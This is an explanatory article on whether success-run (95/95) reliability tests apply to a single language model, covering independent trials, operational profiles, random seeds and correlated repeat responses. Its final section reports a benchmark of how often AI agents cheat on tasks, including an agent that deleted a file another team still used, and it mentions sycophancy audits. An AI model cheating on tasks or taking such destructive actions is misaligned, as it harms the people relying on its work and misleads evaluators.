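# What counts as an independent trial when testing a single AI model

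## How a success-run test works and what it assumes

A success-run test is a pass/fail test in which a preset number of trials must all pass to support a claim about reliability. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (Luko, 1997), a review for the engineering society SAE, defines a success run as "a series of n independent tests without failure". In the best-known version, an engineer tests 59 units and, if none fails, claims 95% confidence that at least 95% of the units the process makes would pass. Quality engineers shorten this to "95/95".

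Some people who evaluate language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now apply the same arithmetic to the models' answers. Whether this is valid depends on what "independent" means in Luko's definition. An AI model under test is one fixed object that answers many questions, so it is not obvious what corresponds to the separate units a factory makes.

### Where the number 59 comes from

A unit is one separately made item, such as a moulded plastic part. A lot is a group of units that a factory made together under the same conditions. A written requirement defines in advance what counts as a failure. The standards body ASTM's guide to tests with no failures, *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound For a Fraction* (2008), uses a machine that moulds car parts as its running example. An inspector looks for "short shots", which are incomplete parts, and marks each part as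 pass or fail.

Call the chance that a unit passes R, the reliability of the process. If one unit passes with probability R, two both pass with probability R × R, and n units all pass with probability R^n. For a process that is exactly 95% reliable, the chance of a clean run is about 60% with 10 units, 21% with 30 and 4.85% with 59. A long clean run is therefore hard to get from a process that is no better than 95%. The engineer picks a confidence level C and makes the run long enough that a process of reliability R would get through it with probability 1 − C at most:

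R^n = 1 − C, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With R and C both at 0.95, the formula gives 58.4, which the engineer rounds up to 59 units. With both at 0.90, it gives 21.9, so a "90/90" claim needs 22 units. The trade magazine Quality Digest uses these two cases as its examples and calls the method one of the most common grounds for choosing a sample size in pass/fail testing.

An engineer who has already run the test can solve the same equation for the failure rate. After n units without a failure, the upper bound on the fraction failing is 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. In ASTM's example, an inspector checks 400 parts a day. If none has a short shot, the inspector can claim with 90% confidence that the machine spoils no more than 0.574% of its parts. Lowering that bound to 0.4% would take 575 parts without a short shot. The number of units required rises quickly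 with the reliability claimed. At 95% confidence, claiming 99% reliability takes 299 units without a failure, and claiming 99.9% takes 2,995.

A success-run test can allow a failure and still support the same claim if it uses more units. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, calculates that 29 units without a failure support 90% reliability at 95% confidence, as do 46 units with one failure. The zero-failure plan is popular because it needs the fewest units, but it often rejects good processes. A process that is 99% reliable, well above the target for a 59-unit run, still fails that run about 45% of the time.

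### What "95% confidence" means

Collins presents the calculation as an attempt to reject the hypothesis that the process is at most 95% reliable. A process that is exactly 95% reliable would pass 59 straight trials 4.85% of the time, and a worse process would do so less often. If all 59 trials pass, the engineer rejects the hypothesis and concludes that the process is more than 95% reliable. The 95% confidence level means that, over many uses, an engineer who follows this rule will wrongly certify fewer than one in twenty of the substandard processes tested.

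People very often misread confidence as the probability that this particular process is good. For example, a column on the trade site Process Excellence Network says that after 100 units without a failure, there is still a 36.8% probability that the failure rate is above 1%. ASTM's guide defines confidence as "the probability that the unknown parameter is not more than the upper bound". That wording is right only before the inspector draws the sample, while the bound is still random.

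Suppose a factory runs 1,000 processes, each 94% reliable. Each process passes a 59-unit test with probability 0.94^59, or 2.6%, so about 26 of them earn a 95/95 certificate. The test worked as promised, passing fewer than 5% of the bad processes, but the probability that a certified process in this factory is at least 95% reliable is zero.

To get a probability about the process itself, the engineer has to say how plausible each reliability was before the test. Luko reviews a version with a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Under that prior, 58 units with no failures give a 95% probability that R exceeds 0.95. The numbers are nearly the same as the classical ones, but the classical result is not a probability about the process. The 95% probability is only as good as the prior, and few engineers think a process is as likely to be 10% reliable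 as 99%.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

R^n is the chance of a clean run only under four conditions.

- The tester draws the units at random from the process that the claim is about. ASTM asks for a probability sample, in which chance picks the units and each has a known probability of selection. Parts that a supplier has picked out for the occasion do not qualify.
- One failure probability holds throughout. A process may turn out a mixture of better and worse units, and R is then the average over the mixture, but the mixture has to stay put. ASTM extends the result to future production only for as long as the process "remains in statistical control", that is, for as long as its variation is stable.
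- The outcomes do not influence one another and do not share a cause. Multiplying R by R is legitimate only if the news that one unit passed tells the engineer nothing further about the next.
- The pass/fail decision is free of error. An inspector who overlooks defects will record clean runs that never happened, and ASTM corrects for this only where the error rates are known.

The requirement about shared causes is the easiest to break without noticing. Suppose the moulding machine produces two kinds of large lots in equal numbers. Lots made from clean resin contain no bad parts, while lots made from contaminated resin contain 20% bad parts. Overall, 10% of parts are bad, so the process is 90% reliable, short of a 95% target.

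If the inspector draws 59 parts at random from the whole production, the probability that they all pass is 0.9^59, or about 0.2%, so the test works as intended. Suppose the inspector instead chooses one lot by a coin toss and takes all 59 parts from it. Every part passes if the resin was clean, but if it was contaminated, the probability that they all pass is only about 2 in a million. The process therefore passes half the time, although the test was meant to pass a substandard process less than 5% of the time.

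In both versions, each part on its own has a 10% chance of being bad. But the quality of 59 parts from one lot depends on the same resin, so the inspector has in effect looked at one thing 59 times. Testing one part from each of 59 lots would fix this, while testing more parts from the same lot would not help.

The 59 parts from the clean lot are still good evidence about that lot, and are misleading only as evidence about the machine's production in general. A tester therefore cannot say whether a set of trials is independent without first specifying which population the claim covers. The same 59 results can count as 59 trials for a claim about that lot, but as close to one trial for a claim about everything the machine produces.

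### Claims about a process and claims about a small lot

W. Edwards Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, made a related distinction between two purposes of a statistical study. An enumerative study estimates how many units in a given collection belong to some class, as when a buyer wants a fair price for an inventory. An analytic study guides changes to the process that produces the units, to improve what it makes in future. Tests of manufacturing processes are analytic. The success-run formula applies to a process, or to a lot so large that removing the tested units barely changes the proportion of defective units in it.

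In a small lot, every unit the tester removes changes the make-up of the rest. The calculation then needs the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, instead of the binomial distribution behind R^n. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, worked through the consequences at Sandia National Laboratories for a shrinking stockpile of nuclear weapons. If a lot of ten contains one dud, a tester who examines n units misses it with probability (10 − n)/10, so getting that probability down to 10% means examining nine. The binomial formula gives a sample size of 22, which is more than the lot contains.

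| Lot size | Clean units needed for 90/90 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 50 | 18 |
| 532 or more | 22 |

The saving comes with a narrower claim, because the tester learns about these ten weapons and nothing about the next ten that the factory might build. Darby adds that when testing uses up the units, the reliability that can be claimed for the remaining ones is lower. If 37 weapons out of 100 are tested and all pass, the tester can say with 90% confidence that the original hundred held no more than five duds. Any duds must be among the 63 that are left, so the supportable reliability for those drops from 95% to a little over 92%.

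### The parts of a language-model test

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It does this using its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets during training. The weights stay fixed during an ordinary test, so every question goes to exactly the same model.

A prompt is the text a user or tester sends, and a response is the text that comes back. The software builds the response one word at a time, picking each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely word, and at higher settings less likely words have a better chance. The same prompt can therefore get an acceptable response today and an unacceptable one tomorrow, even if the model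 hasn't changed.

Prompts and responses can also form a conversation, where each response depends on everything before it, or an agent run, where the model works through a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. In every case, a judge decides whether the outcome was a failure. The judge may be a person, a program or another language model. In its engineering advice on evaluating agents, the AI company Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a "trial" and the judge a "grader".

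*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows its name and approach from the stress testing of electronics, where engineers raise heat or voltage to expose hidden faults. Broadwater sent the same safety-related prompts to several models repeatedly, with temperature as one of the stresses, and treated each response as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure for the given model, prompt and temperature. Broadwater treats independence as a practical approximation and notes that if responses are correlated, "uncertainty estimates based on independence may be optimistic".

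*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) reports a zero-failure bound. The system it tests uses a language model to turn a plain description of, say, a blood glucose meter into SysMLv2, a formal language for engineering designs. A checking program lists the errors, and the model tries again until the checker finds none. On the first try 309 of 604 cases passed, and after repairs all 604 did. LaVoie and colleagues put 604 into the success-run formula and reported a success probability of at least 99.51% with 95% confidence. They restrict the claim to prompts like those in their benchmark and to the mixture of models they used.

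The 604 cases, however, are 151 prompts, each given to four different models. If the models tend to fail on the same prompts, the four results on each prompt share a cause, much like parts from one lot. In the extreme case, where the four models always succeed or fail together, there are 151 independent trials and the same formula supports only 98.0%. The tolerated failure rate rises from about 0.5% to 2% for the same data.

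In the simplest case, a tester applies the method to a single model. The tester sends it 59 prompts, the judge finds nothing wrong with any of the 59 responses, and the tester reports 95% confidence that the model responds acceptably at least 95% of the time. Each response corresponds to a manufactured unit, and the judge corresponds to the inspector. It is much less clear what corresponds to the lot, or to the random draw from production, when all 59 responses come from one set of weights. Until that is settled, the "95/95" result rests partly on the assumption that the test is valid for a single model.

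## Where the randomness comes from when there is only one model

If a tester sends 59 prompts to one language model and counts units the way a factory does, the sample size is one. The population size is also one, because every copy of the model runs the same weights and has the same defects. Testing that model is therefore a census, which leaves no random selection of units for a confidence level to describe.

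A stronger form of the objection is that a frozen program, one whose code and settings no longer change, always gives the same output for the same input, so it either fails on that input or it does not. Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, wrote that software "either works" in its context of use "or it doesn't". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) argues at length that statistics suits mechanical parts, which corrode, wear out and vary in manufacture, but that software does none of this, so an engineer who asks for its reliability should expect the answer "either a '1' or a '0'". On this view, R in the success-run formula can only be 0 or 1, so R^n equals R, and 59 trials provide no more evidence than one.

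### The random draw is the demand

When testing a single language model, a tester can draw demands at random, where a demand is one complete occasion of use on which the system must perform. The model stays fixed while the demands vary. ASTM's inspector likewise had only one moulding machine and drew from the parts it made, and nobody would call that test a census of one machine. The objection is largely correct about the program, but it rests on the mistaken assumption that the program must be what is drawn at random.

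Engineers who test safety-critical software reached this answer decades ago. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) distinguish how a fault causes a failure from the pattern of failures that users see. The mechanism is deterministic, so a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone repairs the program. The pattern is still uncertain because nobody knows which inputs the program will receive next or which of them will make it fail.

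Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define the quantity to estimate. They start from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands that arise in actual use. The failure probability per demand, written p, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from that profile:

p = Σ P(x) × f(x)

The sum runs over all possible demands x. P(x) is the probability of demand x, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Every f(x) is 0 or 1, as Daniels and Tudor insist, but p can be anything from 0 to 1. The reliability R of the factory test corresponds to 1 − p.

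In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, Ladkin (2017) represents each demand on a program as balls in an urn, with many balls for a common demand and few for a rare one. A ball is white if the program succeeds on that demand and black if it fails. The share of black balls is p. The balls never change colour, but someone who repeatedly draws one blind, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs will still see an unpredictable series of colours.

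A model's failure probability, p, is defined only for a given pattern of use. Suppose a shop runs a support model at temperature zero, and the model answers every question correctly except those about returning goods from abroad, which it always gets wrong. If 5% of customers' questions are about foreign returns, p is 5%. At another shop, where 40% of questions are about foreign returns, the same model has a p of 40%.

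*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) centres its argument about how to assess such models on this point. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. By the formula, a user who draws nine in ten questions from the easier set would see failures about 13% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 41%.

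The weighting by frequency also explains why a count of known bugs is a poor guide to p. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

### Why the outcomes are independent trials

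The definition gives p a meaning, but it does not yet show that 59 results from one model follow the R^n rule. Above temperature zero, a language model can also pass and fail on the same prompt, so f(x) is no longer simply 0 or 1. Let q(x) be the probability that the model fails on a single attempt at prompt x. Then

p = Σ P(x) × q(x) = E[q(X)],

where E[q(X)] is the average of q over prompts X drawn from the operational profile.

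Suppose the tester draws n prompts independently from the profile, keeps the model frozen, resets it before each prompt, takes one response to each and judges every response correctly. The outcomes are then exactly independent trials, each with failure probability p.

1. Take a single trial. Before the draw, any prompt may come up, so the chance of a failure is the average of q over the profile, which is p. This is the same for every trial, because every prompt comes from the same profile and goes to the same model.
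2. Now suppose the tester has drawn the prompts X₁ to Xₙ. Thanks to the resets and the fresh random choices, no response influences another. The chance that all n pass is therefore (1 − q(X₁)) × … × (1 − q(Xₙ)).
3. Average that product over the prompts that might have come up. Because the draws are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Each average is 1 − p, so the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n.

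For any other pattern of results, the tester replaces 1 − q with q wherever a failure occurs, and the same steps give a factor of p for each failure and 1 − p for each pass. The trials are therefore independent with a common failure probability p, however much q varies from prompt to prompt.

Suppose the model fails half the time on 10% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Then p is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. A draw passes if it picks a prompt on which the model never fails (probability 0.90), or if it picks one of the other prompts and the model succeeds (probability 0.05). The chance that 59 draws all pass is therefore 0.95^59, or 4.85%, the same as for moulded parts.

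A model that always fails on 5% of prompts has the same 4.85% chance of a clean run, and so does one that fails 5% of the time on every prompt. A developer cannot distinguish these models using only the pass/fail record. This makes it harder to find the bad prompts but does not affect the bound on p. The result does depend on taking one response per prompt, because two responses to the same prompt share its q, so their outcomes are correlated.

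All 59 responses come from the same weights, and those weights stay the same in every future use covered by a claim about this model. They therefore affect only the level of p and cannot make outcomes vary together. The shared resin in the earlier example was a problem because the inspector wanted to know about the machine's whole production, and the resin changed from lot to lot. Weights would likewise vary across the uses covered by a claim about language models in general, and the original objection would then be right because the tester has looked at only one model.

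The trials can be independent even though a tester who has seen 50 passes rightly becomes more confident about the 51st trial. The tester doesn't know p, the probability of a pass, and the 50 passes are evidence about it. For any given value of p, they change nothing about the next trial. The same is true of flips of a coin with an unknown bias.

### What has to hold during the test

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote for engineers who do the arithmetic without first proving that it applies. Assessors had told Ladkin and Littlewood about developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from a log of failure-free operation and read off a safety rating. The arithmetic is the same as for a factory test, but they insist that the result is meaningless unless the developer has shown that several conditions hold.

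Nothing may carry over from one trial to the next. Many reactor protection systems meet this condition because they return to a fixed starting state after each use. Memory within a trial is allowed, so a controller that stores a series of temperatures to detect a rapid rise can still qualify, as long as everything it receives between resets counts as a single input. For a language model, a prompt in a fresh conversation meets the condition if any memory feature is switched off. A whole conversation can likewise count as a single input.

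The failure probability must stay constant. For a language model, this means freezing the weights. Zhao adds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the settings for picking words, the documents the model can retrieve, the filters, the caches and the routing of requests. A company that hosts a model can change any of these during a test without telling the tester.

The demands in the test must have the same distribution as the demands in future use, and Ladkin and Littlewood say a similar distribution is not enough. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its job. That combination never appears in the log of past use, but it occurs now and then in a new application. A modest claim doesn't need an identical distribution, because changing 1% of the demands can raise the failure probability p by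 at most one percentage point. That increase hardly matters to a claim of 95% reliability, but it would invalidate a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

Testing must catch every failure and raise no false alarms. Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement includes failures that another failure hides. If a judge overlooks half of a model's failures, 59 clean verdicts support an upper bound on p of only about 10%, not the 5% the tester believes.

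### A model that picks its words at random

Ladkin and Littlewood also require the program to be deterministic, which seems to rule out any language model above temperature zero. They conclude that the arithmetic does not apply to Linux, for example, because it does not start from a defined state. Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at startup so that the leftover contents can seed its random-number generator.

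Littlewood and Strigini had already addressed this problem in their guidelines for the space agency. They observed that programs often look unpredictable because their behaviour depends on things nobody records, such as how busy the computer is. They advised treating every such factor as part of the input. When software picks words at random, it uses numbers that it computes from a starting value, the seed. The prompt and the seed together determine the response if the hardware computes exactly the same probabilities each time. If the input includes both the prompt and the seed, the model is a deterministic program again, and q(x) is the share of seeds on which it fails on prompt x.

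In the urn, each prompt now has one ball for every possible seed. In the earlier example, half the balls of each troublesome prompt are black, which makes 5% of all the balls black. Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* allows for something similar by treating a program with a random step as several programs, one for each possible outcome. He warns that the number of programs grows very quickly when there are many such steps. A 300-word response involves hundreds of random choices, so nobody could list every way it could turn out, but the tester only needs to draw one at random.

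The determinism requirement therefore means that each trial needs a fresh seed, drawn independently of the others. Leftover memory is a doubtful source of randomness because it may make one run depend on the previous one. Some testers instead fix a single seed so that they can repeat the test exactly. Their 59 outcomes are still independent, but they measure the model's failure probability with that one seed, which may differ from the failure probability users get.

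Zhao points out that requests can share other hidden inputs, such as caches, retrieved documents and routes through the provider's servers. If a tester sends all 59 prompts in the same minute and they pass through one faulty server, the outcomes share a cause. Spreading the prompts over days would make that less likely.

### Ten thousand tests of one reactor control system

Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues applied this reasoning to a single control system at Idaho National Laboratory in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (2017), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An expert panel had earlier told the commission that software failure is "basically a deterministic process", which engineers describe with probabilities because they cannot account for all the variables behind it.

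The control system monitors an experimental cooling loop in a test reactor. If the pressure, temperature or flow in the loop crosses a limit, the system must send a trip signal, which shuts the reactor down. A demand was an accident that required a trip. The goal was a p of 1 in 10,000.

The team drew demands from the reactor's existing risk assessment, which lists combinations of component failures that lead to such an accident and estimates how often each occurs. They made 10,000 draws from the top 200 combinations, in proportion to their frequency and with replacement, so a common accident could come up many times, as it would in use. They also chose details at random, such as the size of a pipe break or the time a valve took to close. A simulator calculated the resulting sensor readings for every tenth of a second, and a computer fed them to the control system as electrical signals.

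The team ran all 10,000 scenarios twice. The first run produced 27 late trips, 964 early ones and one apparent failure to trip. Before the second run, they calibrated the equipment more accurately, stopped adding artificial noise to the signals and put a reset at the end of each scenario. The second run produced 9,939 trips within the expected time window, 45 late and 16 early. They traced these 61 anomalies to small inaccuracies in the input and output hardware, and they counted no software failures. With a uniform prior, they estimated the software's p at 1 in 10,000 on average, with a 95% probability that it was below 3 in 10,000.

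This supposedly deterministic system could give slightly different results when the same scenario was run twice, because its internal cycle took anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and was not synchronised with the test computer. The timing was a hidden input, much like a language model's random seed.

That makes the apparent failure to trip harder to dismiss. The team reran the scenario 100 times, saw no failure and attributed the original result to the test set-up. One clean rerun is enough to clear software that always or never fails on a given input, but even 100 are not enough if chance plays a part: a scenario that fails 1% of the time gives 100 clean reruns in a row 37% of the time. The team had other grounds for their view, including the clean second run, but counting one failure in 10,000 would have given an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000 by their method. A tester who sees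 a language model fail once and cannot reproduce the failure has no good reason to leave it out of the results.

The result also depends on a simplified profile. Chu and colleagues assumed that the reactor was always at full power and made a pump seizure as likely as an ordinary pump stoppage, although they expected stoppages to be much more common. The 10,000 trials are therefore strong evidence about the accidents the team modelled but weaker evidence about those the reactor would really have.

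### What the critics get right

Daniels and Tudor argue that software has no failure rate, and they also give examples in which a long run without failures is worthless. One program adds one to a counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times, then fails on the next run because the counter overflows. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

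Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that neither example is a series of proper trials. A tester must first define a trial by its starting state, the input that triggers it and the outcome. The program with the counter never returns to its starting state, so each run depends on the ones before it. In the leap-year case, the date is an input, and the test covered none of the dates the claim is about. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year test a textbook mistake and do not see it as a reason to give up statistical evidence.

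These replies are correct, but the critics still have a good point. The 65,535 passes look exactly like the passes of a sound program, and nothing in the record shows that a condition has failed. Evidence that the trials are independent has to come from knowledge of how the system works, and that knowledge can be wrong. Ladkin himself describes a ship's radar that stopped working when researchers jammed GPS signals. The manufacturer had said the radar did not use GPS, but one small component did.

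The critics also cite hidden modes, such as the flight simulator in Microsoft's Excel 97, which opened after a particular series of keystrokes. Ladkin answers that if ordinary users hit on such a trigger by chance, its frequency is part of p. He concedes that a trigger that does not arise by chance is a real difficulty. An attacker who knows the trigger is not drawing inputs from the operational profile, so p does not measure how often the attacker will succeed.

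Both sides agree that testing cannot establish extreme reliability in advance. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini add that many safety systems need much less reliability than that. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain needed a p no higher than 1 in 1,000, because there were other protections if it failed, and engineers used statistical testing to show that it met this requirement.

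Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption of a constant failure probability may hold for a simple safety interlock that keeps no state. A frozen language model that answers each prompt in a fresh conversation is closer in this respect to the interlock than to most ordinary software. The model is far more complicated inside, but the proof does not depend on the system being simple.

A claim about one model has to state details that can go unstated in a claim about moulded parts. Zhao's hypothetical example for a customer-support model specifies the customers, takes one billing-dispute conversation as the demand, and requires 95% confidence that the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. By the success-run formula, 119 randomly drawn conversations without a serious failure would be enough. The table matches the parts of such a test to those of the factory test.

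| In the factory | For one model | What the tester must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Process: one moulding machine running steadily | The frozen model, with the operational profile that supplies its demands | The model, its settings and the pattern of use do not change |
| Unit: one part | One demand and the model's response to it | A reset and a fresh seed for each demand, and one response per prompt |
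| Lot: parts made from the same resin | A cluster: demands or responses that share a cause, such as prompts made from one template | Independent draws from the whole profile |
| Failure: a short shot | A response that breaks the written requirement | A judge that misses no failures and raises no false alarms |
| Reliability R: the chance that a part passes | 1 − p, the chance that the model passes on a random demand | The claim names the profile |

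## Several responses to the same prompt

A tester who draws 59 prompts at random and takes one response to each has 59 independent trials. Many testers instead take several responses to each prompt, because writing a good prompt takes work and generating another response takes very little. Above temperature zero, the model samples its words afresh for each response. But all the responses to a prompt share that prompt's failure probability q, so ten responses to one prompt can provide much less evidence than one response to each of ten prompts.

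### The chance of a clean run

Suppose the tester draws k prompts from the operational profile and takes m responses to each. For any one prompt, the m responses are independent and all pass with probability (1 − q)^m. Nobody knows in advance which prompt will come up, so the tester averages this over the profile. The k prompts are separate draws, so the averages multiply:

chance of a clean run = (E[(1 − q)^m])^k

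With one response per prompt, the average is 1 − p and the formula becomes (1 − p)^k, the success-run rule. With more than one, the chance of a clean run also depends on how the model's failures are spread over the prompts. The table shows this chance for three models, each with a p of 5%.

| Test | Fails 5% of the time on every prompt | Fails half the time on 10% of prompts | Always fails on 5% of prompts |
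|---|---|---|---|
| 59 prompts, one response each | 4.85% | 4.85% | 4.85% |
| 6 prompts, ten responses each | 4.6% | 53% | 74% |
| 1 prompt, 59 responses | 4.85% | 90% | 95% |

A 95/95 test should pass a model this bad less than 5% of the time. With six prompts and ten responses each, the model that always fails on its bad prompts passes 74% of the time (0.95^6). All ten responses to a prompt have the same result, so the tester has 60 responses but only six trials. If the tester sends a single prompt 59 times, that model passes unless the prompt is one of the bad 5%.

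For any model, the chance of a clean run is at most (1 − p)^k, because a prompt that passes m times must have passed the first time, and at least (1 − p)^(km), because concentrating the same number of failures on fewer prompts makes clean runs more likely. A tester who doesn't know how q varies can therefore safely count each randomly drawn prompt as one trial, but no more than one.

The points above concern claims about the whole profile. If a bank's chatbot opens every conversation with the same request for a summary of the customer's account, the bank may care about that one prompt. Then 59 responses to it are 59 independent trials, and if none of them fails, they support the 95/95 claim for that prompt alone.

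### Putting a number on the overlap

The responses to one prompt form a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two outcomes in the same cluster agree. For pass/fail outcomes it is

ρ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p)),

where Var(q) is the variance of q over the profile. If q is the same for every prompt, ρ is 0. If every prompt either always fails or never fails, ρ is 1. For the model that fails half the time on 10% of prompts, ρ is 0.47.

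The correlation makes an estimated failure rate less precise. If km responses were independent, the variance of the share that fail would be p(1 − p)/(km). Each response in fact has m − 1 companions from the same prompt, and each companion adds ρ times as much variance as the response does on its own. The total is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would give an equally precise estimate.

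The loss can be large even when ρ looks small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of clusters of 25 responses with a ρ of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 responses give about as much information as 294 independent ones. Each further repeat of a prompt adds less, because the effective sample size of a single prompt can never exceed 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.1, a tester who sends the same prompt a million times learns no more about p than one who sends ten separate prompts once each.

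### Why the effective sample size is only a rough guide

Putting the effective sample size into the success-run formula may be unreliable. Suppose p is 5%, ρ is 0.171 and the test has six prompts with ten responses each. The design effect is 2.54 and the effective sample size is 23.6, so the formula gives a 30% chance of a clean run (0.95^23.6).

The beta-binomial model gives a different answer. It assumes that q varies between prompts according to a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Two numbers, a and b, set the shape of the curve:

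a = p(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1).

Here a is 0.24 and b is 4.61. The first response to a prompt passes with probability b/(a + b), which is 95%. A pass is evidence that the prompt is one of the easier ones, so the second response then passes with probability (b + 1)/(a + b + 1), or 95.9%. If the first nine responses pass, the tenth passes with probability 98.2%. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives a 0.746 chance that all ten responses pass. The chance that every response passes on all six prompts is 0.746^6, or about 17%.

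The shortcut gives 30% because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, which depends only on p and ρ. A clean run is one extreme outcome, and its probability depends on the whole distribution of q. Two more models with the same p and ρ show how much this matters:

- One never fails on 76% of prompts and fails 21% of the time on the rest. It has a 24% chance of a clean run.
- The other always fails on 0.9% of prompts and fails about 4% of the time on the rest. It has a 7.5% chance.

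These are the two extremes, so no model with this p and ρ could have the 30% chance that the shortcut gives. Kaur calls the shortcut a "first-order heuristic" and recommends the beta-binomial instead. The shortcut is conservative in this example. If all 60 responses pass, the upper bound on p at 95% confidence is 4.9% when they are counted as 60 trials, 8.4% with the beta-binomial and 11.9% with the shortcut.

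The beta-binomial also has a weakness, because the tester has to supply ρ. The tester cannot estimate ρ from a run without failures, since there is no variation to split between prompts and repeats. The value has to come from elsewhere, such as an earlier version of the model that sometimes failed, and it may not apply to the model being tested.

### What measured correlations look like

The figure of 0.171 comes from an audit of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of the truth. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) sent 350 prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini under three sets of standing instructions, and used one of the eight versions as the main judge to score the 8,830 responses from 1 to 5. Keough's statistical tests treated the responses as independent, but Keough also measured the correlation between responses to the same prompt and reported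 a design effect of 5.15. The effective sample size was therefore about 1,716, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main findings still held, including a clear difference between generations of Gemini when Keough compared them prompt by prompt.

Keough's data also show that uneven repeats can shift the average. The 8,830 responses include 433 surplus ones, apparently from failed batches that Keough ran again, and 87 combinations of prompt, model and instructions appear five times. Each of these counts five times as much as it should, as if users sent that prompt five times as often. Keeping one response per combination changed the average score without special instructions only slightly, from 2.21 to 2.22.

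The figure of 0.171 is too low to use as the correlation between repeated responses from a single model. Each of Keough's clusters mixes eight models and three sets of instructions, and these differences make the responses to a prompt less alike than repeats from one model would be. An experiment on creativity shows the size of this effect. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, wording the request in ten ways and collecting 100 responses to each wording from each model.

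Across all 12 models, the wording of the prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas. Differences between models explained 41%, and differences between repeats explained 11%. The remaining 12% came from wordings that suited some models better than others. When only one model is tested, there are no differences between models, and the 12% becomes part of the difference between prompts. The correlation between repeats of the same prompt is then about 0.82, more than twice the pooled share of 0.36. For the number of ideas in each response, the same calculation gives 0.31, compared with a pooled share of 0.04.

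These figures are for graded scores on ten versions of one request, so they are not reliable estimates for a pass/fail test. They do show that ρ is not a fixed property of a model, because the same responses had a correlation of 0.82 by one measure and 0.31 by another. A value measured for one kind of failure may therefore be badly wrong for another.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) includes a stress test in which four models each answered about 225 safety-related prompts three times at temperature zero. On average, 14.4% of responses failed. If repeats were independent, about 65% of prompt-model pairs would have passed all three times. The actual figure was 81.7%, close to the 85.6% expected if each pair always failed or never failed.

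The pattern is clearest in the worst of the four models, which failed on about 32% of its responses. If the three responses to each prompt had failed independently, about 32% of prompts would have had no failures, compared with 68% if each prompt always or never produced a failure. Broadwater reports roughly two-thirds, so for that model the second and third responses added almost no information beyond the first.

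Broadwater concludes that tests with three or fewer responses per prompt systematically underestimate the failure rate. Using fewer responses does reduce the number of prompts on which a tester sees at least one failure, but even one response to each randomly drawn prompt gives the right value of p on average, however intermittent the failures are. Additional responses show which prompts fail only some of the time.

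### Repeated runs of an agent

The same question arises when a tester runs an AI agent on one task several times. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score, 0.8%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and a single cheating run would produce Astra's score of 0.8%. But GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, which 125 equally weighted runs can't produce, so at least some scenarios must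 have had more than one variant.

The number of runs matters less than how alike they are. Suppose a tester draws 25 scenarios at random from the work an agent will do and runs each one five times, and the agent never cheats. If the 125 runs were independent, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that the agent cheats on less than 2.4% of tasks. If the agent instead behaves the same way every time it runs a given scenario, either always cheating or never cheating, there are only 25 independent trials, and the bound is 11.3%.

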